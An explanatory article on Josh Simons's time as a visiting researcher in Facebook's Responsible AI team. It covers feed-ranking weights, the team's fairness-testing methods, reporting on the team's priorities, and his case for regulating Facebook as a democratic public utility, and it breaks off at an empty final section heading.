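# Josh Simons on his time at Facebook and why companies cannot govern their own algorithms

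## Simons's role at Facebook and how its ranking systems worked, 2018 to 2022

Josh Simons is a British political theorist and former Labour minister who worked part-time with Facebook while a doctoral student at Harvard. Before that, he advised the Labour Party in Parliament. He later turned his dissertation on the politics of machine learning into the book *Algorithms for the People*. The New Statesman dates his appointment as director of Labour Together, a think tank close to Keir Starmer, to October 2022. He won the parliamentary seat of Makerfield on 4 July 2024 and left the Commons on 18 May 2026. UK Parliament's official record, *Josh Simons*, lists him as a junior minister in the Cabinet Office from 7 September 2025 and also in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology from 9 January 2026, both until 28 February 2026. He resigned over a PR firm's investigation into journalists,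 which Labour Together had commissioned while he was its director. City AM's *Social media bosses not serious about safety, says MP* reports that he has apologised for commissioning the firm's report, that he denies wanting any journalist investigated, and that an official inquiry cleared him of breaching the ministerial code.

Simons concluded from his time at Facebook that a private company should not have sole control of algorithms that shape public life, however well it uses that control. He also concluded that Facebook's own ethics work failed. His job matters for judging the second claim, which rests partly on what he saw, but not for judging the first.

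### A paid, part-time visitor

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, relies on machine learning models, which are programs that learn patterns from past data to make predictions, such as whether a person will click on a post. Simons worked on how the company should build and use these models. In an early profile, *Joshua Simons*, the think tank New America described him, then a 2019 fellow, as an "advisor and research scientist" on AI ethics at Facebook. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, in a profile from his doctoral years, described the work as part-time and aimed at improving how the company made difficult decisions about machine learning.

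The firmest evidence of Simons's role at Facebook is his own disclosure in a paper on regulating Facebook and Google, published in August 2020. *Utilities for Democracy* (Simons and Ghosh, 2020) identifies him as a visiting researcher in Facebook's Responsible AI team and "a paid consultant to Facebook", and states that the company had no role in producing or reviewing the paper. His co-author, Dipayan Ghosh, had been a privacy and public policy adviser at Facebook from 2015 to 2017, and their publisher, the Brookings Institution, disclosed that it also takes money from Facebook. The fee might have made Simons gentler on the company, but there is little sign that it did, since the paper called for the state to regulate Facebook as a public utility.

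Simons's best-supported job title at Facebook is "visiting research scientist", though accounts vary slightly. CRASSH, a humanities research centre at Cambridge, listed him under that title in the autumn of 2020, and the Social Science Research Council uses it in its description of his book. City AM uses "AI ethics team", which looks like a journalist's paraphrase. Part of the confusion comes from Facebook renaming the team, which began as the Society and AI Lab and became Responsible AI only in 2020, as the journalist Karen Hao (2021) reported in *He got Facebook hooked on AI*.

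Later descriptions of his role sound slightly more senior, though both of these may be true. CRASSH said he was "helping to implement processes and frameworks" for building machine learning systems responsibly. By February 2025, the University of Oxford (2025) said in a talk announcement that he had helped develop the company's ethics strategy for AI. Neither institution describes him as running a product or deciding the order of anyone's feed, and the Responsible AI team was separate from the teams that did this work.

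City AM reported in March 2026 that Simons had spent three years working for Meta, while other accounts of his career date his time there from 2018 to 2022. Both can be right, since late 2018 to early 2022 is little more than three years. Descriptions from the time place him at Facebook in 2019 and in August 2020 but don't give the months he started or left. He had probably left by October 2022, given his job at Labour Together. The available records show only that he worked there part-time for about three years at some point between 2018 and 2022. He has since said that he left because the company did not follow his team's recommendations.

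### From thousands of posts to one feed

In 2020, Simons and Ghosh described Facebook's ranking system, the software that combines many predictions to decide which posts or adverts a person sees and in what order. Their account is short and incomplete, but it is a good guide to how Simons understood the system while he worked there.

The system starts with what they call the inventory, which is every status and photo from a person's friends and every article and video from the groups she likes. They put it at several thousand posts for a typical user at any given moment. In a footnote they give a lower figure, 1,500, which comes from a 2013 Facebook post, and say it could be much higher for people with many friends and groups. Hardly anyone reads the whole inventory, so a post ranked near the bottom is unlikely to be seen.

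Next, hundreds of models each estimate something narrow about this person and a post, such as the probability that she will click on it, like it or share it. These are all forms of engagement, meaning measurable user activity, which also includes comments and emoji reactions. At this stage, the models do not estimate whether the post is true or whether she will be glad tomorrow that she read it.

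The system then has to turn those hundreds of numbers into one order. Simons and Ghosh print no formula, but the simplest way to do it is a weighted sum:

score = (w₁ × p₁) + (w₂ × p₂) + … + (wₙ × pₙ)

Each p is a prediction about one kind of reaction, and each w is a weight that sets how much that kind of reaction counts towards the total score. The post with the highest score goes first.

Simons and Ghosh come closest to discussing the weights in a footnote about adverts. Facebook sells its advertising space through an auction, in which the system estimates the "value" of an advert relative to whatever the user would see in its place. Models predict outcomes that the company assumes are valuable, such as a click, a share or a purchase. Simons and Ghosh point out that the way Facebook defines and combines these predictions is, in effect, its definition of value. The same is true of posts.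 A model can estimate how likely a user is to share a post, but someone at the company has to decide how much a share should count.

The last models are integrity models, which predict whether a post breaks a platform rule so that the ranking system can push it down. Each one covers a particular kind of bad content, such as hate speech or misinformation. If the hate speech model finds that a post is probably hate speech, the system demotes it heavily, "so nobody sees it", as Simons and Ghosh put it. They explain that Facebook needed such models because its feed algorithms tended to boost "all kinds of unpleasant content". Human reviewers could not have done the job alone, since they screen only a minuscule fraction of the billions of items that the algorithms rank.

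An integrity model still only makes predictions, and people have to define hate speech before they can train a model to find it. Simons and Ghosh write that "several studies" have shown that Facebook's definition and detection of hate speech disproportionately demote posts by African Americans, but their footnote cites only two news articles from 2017, one in Reveal and one in the Guardian. Both headlines are about the company's moderation, and neither mentions an algorithm. The claim may well be right, but those two references do not establish it.

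All this describes the system as of August 2020. The clearest change since then came in August 2026, when Meta agreed to let users choose a non-algorithmic feed as part of a settlement with US states over harms to children (Ingram, 2026, *That $18-billion Facebook case is based mostly on vibes*).

### p(click) and the job adverts

Simons and Ghosh use a simple advertising model to show what one of these predictions can do. The model estimates p(click), the probability that a given user will click on a given advert, and learns from a large record of which kinds of people clicked on which kinds of advert.

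They give a hypothetical example in which women tend to engage with adverts for jobs that pay less, on average, than the jobs men engage with. The model learns this pattern and predicts more clicks when it pairs a woman with a lower-paid job, so the system shows women lower-paid jobs.

This can happen without anyone intending it. The employer may have wanted applicants of both sexes. Even if the model never receives a user's sex as an input, other data, such as the pages the user follows, can correlate with it. Simons and Ghosh think people often miss that users mostly see an advert because a model predicts that showing it to people like them will serve the advertiser's objective, and only sometimes because the advertiser chose them.

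The pattern can also reinforce itself. If women see mostly lower-paid jobs, most of their clicks will be on lower-paid jobs, and those clicks become data for the next version of the model. A woman who would have clicked on the better-paid job never saw it, so the data doesn't record her interest. A prediction can therefore widen a gap as well as repeat it. Making the model more accurate wouldn't fix this, because p(click) could correctly predict what each person will do and still carry forward an old inequality that shapes what they do.

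The job example is hypothetical, and it can't establish Simons and Ghosh's claim that powerful machine learning algorithms "always" replicate the inequalities in their training data. For evidence about Facebook in particular, they cite a 2019 paper by Muhammad Ali and colleagues on how the company's advert delivery can lead to biased outcomes. They also mention a housing discrimination charge that the US Department of Housing and Urban Development brought against Facebook in 2019, which was still unresolved when they wrote. In an interview with Numlock News, Hao summarised the charge as saying that white users more often saw houses for sale and minority users more often saw houses for rent. The department had not proved this, but Hao's explanation was that models learn from historical data, which is also the mechanism in the job example. She also said that most of the thousands of models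 Facebook was running had not been vetted for bias.

### Two posts and two weights

These ranking systems don't require advanced mathematics, and the arithmetic of a ranking decision fits in a few lines. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that the hard part of understanding them is working out their effects on society, not following sophisticated technique.

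In this example, which uses invented numbers, a user has two posts in her stock and the ranking system makes only two predictions about each, p(click) and the probability of an angry reaction. (The 2020 paper mentions clicks, likes and shares. Simons added "angry faces" in a BBC interview that City AM reported in 2026.) For post A, p(click) is 0.20 and the probability of an angry reaction is 0.05. For post B, they are 0.30 and 0.01.

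If a click has a weight of 1 and an angry reaction a weight of 5, post A scores 0.20 + (5 × 0.05) = 0.45, and post B scores 0.30 + (5 × 0.01) = 0.35. A comes first, although she is less likely to click on it, and more than half of its score comes from the chance that she will react angrily. If the company sets the weight for angry reactions to zero, A scores 0.20 and B scores 0.30, so B comes first.

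| Weight on an angry reaction | Score of post A | Score of post B | First in the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | B |
| 2.5 | 0.325 | 0.325 | tie |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.35 | A |

Only the weight changes from row to row, while the predictions stay the same, and the order of the two posts flips at a weight of 2.5. Setting the weight to zero is also a choice about what should count, because it ranks the posts by clicks alone.

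Adding an integrity model would not move post B above post A if A were a bad-tempered complaint about the local council that broke none of Facebook's rules. B would rank first only if the system cut A's score by more than 22 per cent, and the integrity model would provide no reason to cut it at all. A more accurate model would not help, because even a perfect one would classify A as breaking no rule, leaving it at the top of the feed with a score of 0.45.

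The company had to choose the weight of 5 before the system could produce a ranking for an integrity model to correct. People who work on integrity or ethics can object to that weight, and they may have good evidence that it does harm. But they have to ask whoever sets the weights to change it, because no integrity model can do so, however accurate it is.

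## The fairness research he published in 2021 and what it left to others to decide

While he was at Facebook, Simons and fifteen colleagues wrote a paper on how to check whether a system treats groups of people fairly. Facebook (2021) announced it on 11 March 2021 with a short summary for general readers. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) describes how one team tried to apply academic ideas about fair algorithms to large, live systems. The sixteen names are in alphabetical order, so readers cannot tell which parts are Simons's.

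### Value and measurement

Bakalar and colleagues separate questions of value, such as how a system should trade off different people's interests, from questions of measurement, such as whether it makes that trade-off in practice. They sort these questions into three levels, using the example of a system that removes bullying posts. At the product level, the company asks whether the system's goals treat people fairly and whether software should remove posts without human review. At the policy level, it asks how the rules should define bullying. At the implementation level, it asks whether the models and the human labellers, who judge posts against the rules, hold every group to the same standard.

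Different people have to fix the problems at each level. Engineers can repair a model and policy staff can rewrite a rule, but an unfair product may need its leaders to rethink its goals and reassign money and staff. Under this scheme, how much weight to give an angry reaction is a product question. Nearly all the mathematics in the paper concerns implementation, which Bakalar and colleagues call "only a small part of the fairness puzzle".

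### The test for models

A system that removes posts can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive (FP) removes an acceptable post, and a false negative (FN) leaves up a post that breaks the rules. Someone has to decide how many false positives one false negative is worth. This number is the cost ratio, c. If the system removes every post whose probability of breaking the rules is above a threshold t, the total cost of its mistakes is

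cost(t) = FP(t) + c × FN(t)

For a post with probability p of breaking the rules, the expected cost of removing it is 1 − p and the expected cost of leaving it up is c × p. Removal is cheaper whenever p is above

t* = 1 / (1 + c)

Bakalar and colleagues give the example of a doctor who thinks a missed cancer is four times as bad as needless chemotherapy. She should treat anyone whose chance of having cancer is above 20 per cent. A platform might decide that hiding a genuine post is ten times as bad as showing spam. Then c is 0.1, and its spam filter should hide only posts that are at least 91 per cent likely to be spam.

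The formula does not depend on how common cancer or spam is in a particular group. So if a mistake is equally bad whichever group it affects, every group should face the same threshold. A shared threshold can still produce unequal error rates. In the cancer example, the doctor applies the 20 per cent threshold to everyone and misses 22 per cent of the women's cancers but 43 per cent of the men's, because more of the men with cancer are in low-risk categories. Many academic definitions of fairness would require her to equalise those rates, but doing so would make at least one group worse off without helping the other.

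Bakalar and colleagues also object that error rates depend on easy cases. A group that often posts "Happy birthday!" will have a lower false positive rate, though no system would have removed those posts. Bad actors could exploit a rule that equalised false negative rates. If they flooded the platform with obvious harassment, the model would catch it, their group's false negative rate would fall, and the system would have to be more lenient with the rest of their posts.

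The test therefore looks only at posts close to the threshold. Engineers estimate what share of them actually break the rules, using a weighted regression because posts with lower scores are much more common and would drag down a simple average. If that share differs significantly between groups, the system is applying different standards to them. Engineers can also use the share, p, to calculate the system's implicit cost ratio, (1 − p) / p.

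### Eighty false posts and sixty

In an invented example, a misinformation model gives a score of 0.8 to 100 posts from group A and 100 from group B, and the ranking system demotes any post that scores 0.8 or more. Reviewers then find that 80 of group A's posts are false but only 60 of group B's. If the model were equally reliable for both groups, a gap this large would occur by chance only about two times in a thousand.

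The system has demoted 20 true posts from group A and 40 from group B. Its decisions in effect treat demoting a true post as 4 times as bad as missing a false one for group A, but only 1.5 times as bad for group B, though probably nobody chose those weights.

Engineers can fix this. They might find that the model had too few training examples from group B, or that it lacked some useful information. Bakalar and colleagues advise looking for such a cause and warn against simply forcing the metric to be equal during training. Suppose the repaired model gives group B's posts a score of 0.6, so that a score now means the same thing for both groups. The company still has to decide at what score to demote a post.

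| Harm of demoting a true post, compared with missing a false one | Threshold | Posts demoted | False posts missed | True posts demoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine times as bad | 0.90 | None | 140 | 0 |
| Twice as bad | 0.67 | All 100 from A | 60 | 20 |
| Equally bad | 0.50 | All 200 | 0 | 60 |

All three policies pass the test because each holds both groups to the same standard. This includes the middle policy, which demotes every one of these posts from group A and none from group B. Research on how much harm false posts do could inform the choice among the policies, but someone still has to weigh that harm against the harm of burying true posts.

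### The test for labellers

The example assumes that the reviewers were right. To check labellers, engineers compare the labellers' verdicts with an expert's on the same posts. A labeller gives only a yes or a no, so the engineers can't look at posts near the threshold this time, and Bakalar and colleagues borrow signal detection theory from psychology instead. The theory assumes that each post gives the labeller some amount of evidence of a violation, and that she flags the post when the evidence passes her personal cut-off. The evidence follows one bell curve for acceptable posts and another, further to the right, for posts that break the rules.

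The labellers' false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR) are enough to recover the cut-off, t, and the distance between the curves, d′:

t = Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR)

d′ = t − Φ⁻¹(FNR)

Here Φ⁻¹ turns a share of the area under a standard bell curve into a position along it. A large d′ means that labellers can easily tell the two kinds of post apart. If φ is the share of posts that break the rules, the cost ratio that would explain the labellers' decisions is

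c = ((1 − φ) / φ) × exp(−t × d′ + d′² / 2)

In another invented case, one post in ten breaks the rules in each group. Labellers wrongly flag 5 per cent of group A's acceptable posts and miss 20 per cent of its violations. For group B, they wrongly flag 20 per cent and miss 5 per cent. The distance d′ is 2.49 for both groups, so the posts are equally easy to judge. But c is about 3.3 for group A and 24 for group B, which means that labellers flag a post from group A once it is 23 per cent likely to break the rules and a post from group B once it is 4 per cent likely. A model trained on these labels will learn the same double standard.

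The method has limits, most of which Bakalar and colleagues admit. A low d′ might mean that a group's posts are hard to judge, or that labellers rush them because they don't care about accuracy. The method also treats the expert as correct. Facebook used the method in Fairness Flow, its internal toolkit for measuring bias. In an interview for VentureBeat's *AI experts warn Facebook's anti-bias tool is completely insufficient*, the AI researcher Os Keyes questioned where the company's experts came from and why they counted as experts.

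A bigger gap is that the paper contains no results from Facebook's own systems. Its examples are all hypothetical, so outsiders can't learn from it how biased any Facebook model was or whether the team made one fairer. Bakalar and colleagues also write that no established methods exist yet for systems that combine models or feed their own outputs back in, and Facebook's news feed does both. They sometimes lacked the data to study particular groups, because platforms rarely record users' race or religion.

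### When the law requires blindness

A model like the one for job adverts could pass these tests. Mike Cook, an AI researcher at Queen Mary University of London, told VentureBeat that by Facebook's standard it might be reasonable to show technology jobs mainly to men if mostly men click on them. Bakalar and colleagues do allow a company to treat groups differently on purpose, for example by giving more weight to mistakes against female publishers, but the law may not permit it.

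Simons took up this problem with Sophia Adams Bhatti and Adrian Weller in *Machine Learning and the Meaning of Equal Treatment* (July 2021). They use a hypothetical discrimination suit against Facebook to argue that a legal duty to ignore group differences can block attempts to make outcomes more equal. If the outcome a model predicts is unevenly spread across racial groups, designers who want to reduce the inequality will often have to take race into account deliberately.

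In *A More Equal Future*, Simons and Frankel (2022) work through a similar case in which a platform owner wants to stop his model from steering women towards adverts for lower-paid jobs. He finds that giving the model each user's gender works best, although it only narrows the gap between men and women. His lawyers then tell him that US law forbids this, because he would be using gender to decide who sees which advert.

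The lawyers are applying what legal scholars call anti-classification, the principle that decisions should not depend on traits such as race or sex. The owner is following anti-subordination, the principle that decisions should not keep one group beneath another. A shop sign banning Black customers violates both, but here the two principles require opposite things. Simons and Frankel think courts have increasingly favoured anti-classification. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the California Law Review, connects US law's commitment to colour-blindness with the fact that most models don't take race as an input.

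The legal obstacle may be smaller than the lawyers' advice suggests. Simons and Frankel write elsewhere in the paper only that the law "may" prevent the owner from acting. Under a settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta (2023) built a system that compares the age, gender and estimated race of the people who see a housing advert with those of the audience the advertiser selected, and adjusts delivery when the two differ widely. The system uses aggregate figures and never receives an individual's race or gender. The Department of Justice has therefore accepted one way of acting on group differences, though Meta started with only housing adverts and planned to add jobs and credit later.

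Simons, Adams Bhatti and Weller set out three policies. The law could keep requiring institutions to ignore protected traits such as race and sex. It could let institutions use those traits to reduce inequality in a few areas, with industry taking the lead in defining them. Or the government could require institutions to consider how to make outcomes more equal, and permit them to use protected traits to do it. Anyone who thinks sorting people by race or sex is wrong in itself will reject the last two, however unequal the outcomes are.

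### Why the team worked on bias

Karen Hao's investigation of the Responsible AI team appeared on the same day as *Fairness On The Ground*. The Next Web's *Facebook's feckless Fairness Flow won't fix its broken AI* (2021) mentions an allegation that Facebook timed the paper to coincide with it, but the shared date alone doesn't prove it. Hao's main subject was Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who led the team and was one of Simons's co-authors.

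The team started in April 2018 with five people and a broad brief, Hao reported. One early proposal was to reduce polarisation by hiding comments that expressed extreme views unless a user chose to see them. Members also hoped the team could one day stop AI projects that broke its guidelines. On 20 September 2018, Mark Zuckerberg met Quiñonero to ask about bias in the company's content moderation models. Three weeks earlier, Donald Trump had promoted the hashtag #StopTheBias, which accused technology companies of suppressing conservatives. Bias became the team's top priority, and the team got more money and staff. It never received a mandate to change the recommendation systems in ways that might limit misinformation, and Hao found that no other team had one either.

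Hao argues that Facebook put growth first. In her account, work on bias could help fend off regulation, whereas tackling misinformation and polarisation would have meant giving up some engagement. Her evidence about what the team worked on is stronger than her evidence about why. She later told Hickey, in an interview for Numlock News, that she wasn't sure whether Zuckerberg and Quiñonero had explicitly discussed #StopTheBias. Facebook denied the motive, and a spokesperson told her that the company had built the team "because it was the right thing to do".

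She also found two groups inside Facebook using opposite definitions of fairness. Under the Responsible AI team's guidance for Fairness Flow, a fair model should flag more conservative posts if conservatives posted more misinformation than liberals. The middle policy in the table counts as fair by this reasoning. But members of the policy team under Joel Kaplan, a Facebook vice president, held that a fair model should not affect conservatives more than liberals. A former researcher told Hao that these policy team members had blocked a model for detecting medical misinformation until its developers removed the difference between its effects on conservatives and liberals. He said that the model had noticeably reduced the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns and that the change would have made it useless.

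That story comes from one anonymous source, and many of the incidents Hao describes happened before Facebook adopted Fairness Flow. A spokesperson for Kaplan's team denied that there was a pattern and would not comment on the record about retraining misinformation models. If the researcher is right, the problem was in the part of the process that *Fairness On The Ground* left to others. The fairness team could explain what it considered a fair model, but its guidelines were not binding and the policy team could block a launch.

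Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, called Hao's core narrative incorrect but didn't dispute the facts she reported, according to VentureBeat's *Facebook, Google, and the tension between profits and fairness*. Facebook's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, accused her on Twitter of neglecting "journalistic fairness", according to The Next Web's *Facebook AI boss Yann LeCun goes off in Twitter rant* (2021). More substantively, the company said it spread the work on misinformation across the teams with the relevant expertise. Schroepfer had earlier told Hao that important, poorly defined problems needed dedicated teams.

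### The company's account of its achievements

Three weeks after Hao's article, Facebook's *How we're using Fairness Flow to help build AI that works better* (2021) described the company's progress. Instagram's integrity teams were already using the toolkit to assess bias in their models, and Instagram aimed to extend these assessments to all its models by the end of 2022. Facebook was also starting to use it to look for errors in its advertising system. Its use was optional, though the company hoped to require full fairness assessments eventually. Hao had reported that staff pay still depended on engagement and growth, which gave product teams little reason to use the toolkit voluntarily. Facebook also warned that the right measure for a bullying model might be the wrong one for ranking the news feed.

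Facebook published few findings from its Fairness Flow toolkit. It first tried the toolkit on an algorithm that recommended jobs. But when it presented the work in May 2018, it didn't say whether it had found any bias, as Quartz's *Facebook says it has a tool to detect bias* noted at the time.

In its longer account of its Responsible AI work in 2022, Meta listed the housing advert system, two new datasets for measuring bias in language models, and a survey that let Instagram users state their race without the company seeing any individual's answer. It had also added a tab with the most recent posts from friends and groups, put "Show More" and "Show Less" buttons on some posts, and built a prototype of a tool for explaining its AI systems to the public. Some of these changes gave users more control over their feeds. But Meta published no figures there on how much fairer any system had become,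 and didn't mention misinformation or polarisation. Other Meta teams may have been working on both, but the omission fits Hao's description of what the Responsible AI team was for.

Simons does not appear in Hao's article, and he doesn't seem to have commented publicly on it or on Meta's 2022 account. His 2026 complaint that the company had ignored his team's recommendations is closer to Hao's version than to Meta's.

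## The case for public regulation he made from 2020 to 2023

Simons made his main case against Facebook's control of its algorithms in August 2020, while the company was still paying him and seven months before *Fairness On The Ground* and Hao's investigation came out. His case does not depend on whether the Responsible AI team did good work or whether anyone at Facebook listened to the team.

### The argument from unilateral control

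Simons and Ghosh spread the argument over several pages, but it comes down to six steps:

1. Facebook's ranking system shapes public debate, because it largely determines which news and posts people see.
2. Nobody can design such a system neutrally. Every design favours some groups' interests over others', and some values over others.
3. Citizens disagree deeply about which interests and values should come first.
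4. In a democracy, a private power that shapes the basic terms of citizens' common life should answer to the public.
5. Facebook makes these design choices alone and does not have to answer to the public for them.
6. So Facebook's control is objectionable, whatever algorithms it builds.

The moral argument depends mostly on the claim that those who hold private power should answer to the public. Simons and Ghosh call this the principle of public accountability and take it from American reformers of the early twentieth century.

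As evidence of Facebook's influence on debate, they write that half of Americans got news from it and that it supplied 27 per cent of the outside traffic to news websites. Their claim that more than 70 per cent of all internet traffic goes through sites owned by Facebook and Google is much less reliable. In a footnote, they trace that number to a blogger's 2017 analysis of one analytics company's network and cite an article that calls it wrong. The argument doesn't depend on this figure, because it requires only that ranking affects what a great many people read.

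Simons and Ghosh take their example of disagreement from May 2020, when Donald Trump responded to the protests over the killing of George Floyd with a post saying that "when the looting starts, the shooting starts". Twitter hid the post for glorifying violence, and Facebook took no action. They don't say which company was right. People disagreed about whether Facebook should exempt politicians from the models that demote hate speech and misinformation, and Facebook could impose its own answer.

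A newspaper owner also decides what goes on the front page, so the argument might seem to apply to newspapers too. Simons and Ghosh reply that reputable editors consider the public interest and work within professional standards and the law, whereas Facebook sets its own standards. This reply is weak because it depends on how well editors use their power, and the argument is supposed to hold however well Facebook uses its own. Scale is a better answer, because a reader can buy a different newspaper, but someone who leaves Facebook also leaves behind the friends and groups that use it.

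That answer makes the argument depend partly on how much competition Facebook faces, because the easier it is for people to get their news and conversation elsewhere, the more Facebook resembles a very large newspaper. Simons and Ghosh take no firm position on whether Facebook is a natural monopoly, meaning a firm in a market that tends towards a single supplier. In November 2025 a federal judge ruled that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition regulator, had not proved that Meta still held a monopoly, given rivals such as TikTok. The ruling depended on how the market was defined and doesn't settle who should govern public debate.

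### Why better ethics work is no answer

If Facebook had accepted every recommendation its Responsible AI team ever made, including one to cut the weight on angry reactions from 5 to zero, its users might have been better off. But Facebook would still have chosen the new weight and could have restored the old one a week later, without needing anyone's consent either time. The team's fairness tests also leave the choice of standard to Facebook.

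By the same reasoning, the argument would be no stronger if Facebook had ignored every recommendation. That would be evidence for a separate claim, that its ethics work failed, which Simons and Ghosh touch on only in their footnotes. In one, they write that states and large corporations with unilateral power don't restrain themselves voluntarily, and that "the best intentions and most earnest commitments erode over time" without a credible threat of force. They cite a 1989 article about the institutions of seventeenth-century England, which is not evidence about Facebook. In another, they criticise Facebook's Oversight Board, which was set up to review the company's decisions on content. They write that its jurisdiction covered only what human reviewers removed, so it dealt with a minimal part of what Facebook does.

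They never say in the paper that Facebook had ignored its own staff's advice. This proves little, because a consultant still working for the company might have kept such a complaint to himself.

Ghosh defended the proposal on different grounds in the Columbia Journalism Review's *Can we make Facebook and Google "democratic utilities?"* (2020), an article based on its discussion with both men. He argued that Facebook was a monopoly and had used its market power to cause broad social harm, so the state should regulate it as a utility. Facebook could answer that argument by losing market share or doing less harm. Simons talked instead about concentrations of power, such as railways and oil trusts, that "matter for democracy in different kinds of ways", an argument Facebook could not answer by behaving better.

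González-Bailón (2026) takes a similar view in *The Hardest Part Is Always People*. She argues that the design of an information system cannot by itself guarantee that the system serves collective goals, and that people have to assert authority over how its priorities are defined.

### What Facebook would have to do

Simons and Ghosh propose combining competition law, changes to corporate governance and public utility regulation. They reject the idea that governments must choose between breaking up Facebook and regulating it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *From Private Bads to Public Goods* likewise describes utility regulation as compatible with making Facebook sell Instagram, and as still useful after a break-up.

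Under their competition reforms, Facebook would face a special review whenever it wanted to buy another company, and it would have to prove that the purchase would not harm competition. Anyone bringing a competition case against it would also have less to prove. Simons and Ghosh think courts have worried too much about punishing innocent firms and too little about letting guilty ones go. They cite the FTC's investigation of Google, which ended in 2013, as a sign of how hard such cases are under current law. Google could explain nearly every suspicious practice as an attempt to improve its search results.

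They also want competition authorities to rely less on lawsuits after the event and more on rules made in advance. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, made a similar case after Meta's settlement with US states over harms to children. The settlement requires Meta to make design changes for underage users and pay between $12 billion and $17.1 billion. Kak said in Democracy Now!'s *As Meta Agrees to $17B Settlement, Now Is the Time to Regulate* (2026) that governments could not rely on fines and litigation once the harm had happened.

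Competition alone would not satisfy Simons and Ghosh, because rival platforms could all rank posts by predicted engagement without consulting anyone. They therefore focus mainly on the idea of a public utility. They use the term in an older and broader sense than today's, which suggests a natural monopoly that sells something like water or electricity. They trace the older sense to *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), in which the Supreme Court let Illinois regulate the price of storing grain because grain warehouses were businesses "affected with a public interest". By 1926, the economist John Maurice Clark's list of utilities included radio, flood prevention and public health. On this view, a company counts as a utility because of how much of public life depends on it.

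They slightly overstate the legal support for their case. To show how *Munn* supported later regulation, they quote Justice John Marshall Harlan on the public's rights in places of amusement. But Harlan was dissenting in the Civil Rights Cases of 1883, and the majority struck down the law he was defending.

As a utility, Facebook would have four kinds of duty, most likely under a new federal law. The first would be to respect public values such as equal access, non-discrimination, safety and privacy. Facebook would have to redesign p(click), the model that predicts clicks on adverts, so that it stopped steering women towards lower-paid jobs. The company could choose the technical method, but would have to explain it to regulators and the public.

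Transparency is the next duty, and Simons and Ghosh would require different information for different audiences. The public would get a plain account of what the ranking system is designed to do, with summary statistics on its results. Facebook would not have to publish its source code. Regulators could demand training data and a list of each model's inputs and the outcomes it predicts. Independent researchers could get anonymised data that regulators had vetted. Companies have sometimes offered researchers access voluntarily, but Belli (2026), who co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team, writes in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* that without a law behind it, companies could withdraw that access at any time.

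Facebook would also have to build internal firewalls, the main change to corporate governance that the paper proposes. Staff who make decisions about public debate would work separately from the advertising business, much as newspapers try to keep their editors away from their advertisers. Simons and Ghosh concede that there are valid doubts about how well this works at newspapers. Firewalls would at least address one problem Hao later reported, that Facebook tied staff pay to engagement and growth.

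The last duty is democratic governance, which Simons and Ghosh consider the most important. Facebook would have to bring citizens into its decisions through two kinds of meeting:

- **Citizen juries** would help to design important content moderation models. They could also vote on changes to the rules about prohibited content, and if a majority rejected a change, Facebook would have to come back with a different proposal. Larger juries, drawn from across the country, would take on harder questions such as political advertising, and their verdicts would be open to later review.
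- **Mini-publics**, which are small assemblies of citizens, would meet monthly on a topic agreed between federal regulators and company executives. They would mainly gather information, for example about which harms people worry about most.

Only this last duty directly changes who decides. Transparency might reveal that an angry reaction has a weight of 5, and a firewall might keep the advertising staff away from it, but Facebook would still set the weight. Even with juries, if they can only accept or reject Facebook's proposals, they cannot remove a weight that Facebook has no wish to change. The larger juries could take up the question, but Simons and Ghosh suggest leaving Facebook to explore how best to carry out those juries' recommendations, which would give it a lot of freedom in handling any it disliked.

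### From the paper to the book

Simons kept making this case over the next three years. In 2021, Alina Utrata, host of the podcast *The Anti-Dystopians*, interviewed him for an episode titled "Is Facebook (and Google) a Public Utility?" They discussed why machine learning is political and whether Facebook and Google should become "democratic utilities". The episode notes describe him as a doctoral candidate and a Labour candidate for local office, but don't mention his work for Facebook.

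His 2022 paper with Frankel strengthens the claim that nobody can design these systems neutrally. Simons and Frankel argue that in some cases, and perhaps in all, an organisation has to choose between deliberately reducing an inequality and accepting that its system will reproduce it. They also draw on Aristotle's principle that like cases deserve like treatment. The principle leaves open which likenesses matter, and they write that citizens in a democracy never finally settle that question. Their example is an imaginary social media platform, and they do not name Facebook as its model.

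In *Algorithms for the People* (2023), Simons extended the argument to police forces, courts and welfare agencies that use predictions to make decisions. The philosopher Lily Hu, who reviewed the book for the Boston Review (2024), describes two main proposals. One is an AI Equality Act, which would require institutions that use predictive tools to show that they had made reasonable efforts not to compound social inequalities, and in some contexts to reduce them. The law would then rely less on individuals to sue.

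The other proposal develops the public utility idea. The 2020 paper already proposed involving citizens, but according to Hu, the book is explicit about the danger of leaving them out. Simons thinks handing control of public debate to state-appointed regulators would itself threaten political equality, so he believes citizens must help design the infrastructure. He cares less about which values a tool favours today than about how people question and revise them over time.

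The book is harsher about Facebook than the paper was. In *Review of Josh Simons' Book "Algorithms for the People"*, Klikauer (2025) quotes Simons as writing that "Facebook is the problem, not the solution", and that the company hides its power behind "anodyne techno-babble". Simons writes that if people see too much lying and abuse, it is because Facebook built a ranking system that amplifies them. The book also repeats the doubtful figure of 70 per cent of internet traffic.

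Hu calls Simons an industry insider, but neither she nor Klikauer reports him saying that Facebook had ignored its staff's recommendations. Both were more interested in his political theory than in his career, so they might have left out a brief remark, but they would have been less likely to leave out a major accusation from a former member of the team.

Both reviewers like the book but doubt that its remedies are strong enough. Hu asks whether firewalls and citizens' assemblies could overcome a profit-driven economy, and thinks Simons gives the problem too little attention. Klikauer, writing from the left, mocks the hope that regulation will fix capitalism, though he calls the utility proposal "surprisingly good". These doubts concern whether Simons's proposals could succeed, and don't refute his objection to unilateral control.

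Hu also thinks Simons is too kind to the human decision-makers whom algorithms replace. He contrasts a tool that helps child welfare staff in Pennsylvania decide which reports of abuse to investigate with an imagined caseworker who is empathetic and well informed. Hu points out that real caseworkers can be biased or exhausted, and that keeping the old system is also a political choice. Her point applies to Facebook too, where showing posts in chronological order would remove the predictions but favour people who post often.

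### High costs and captured regulators

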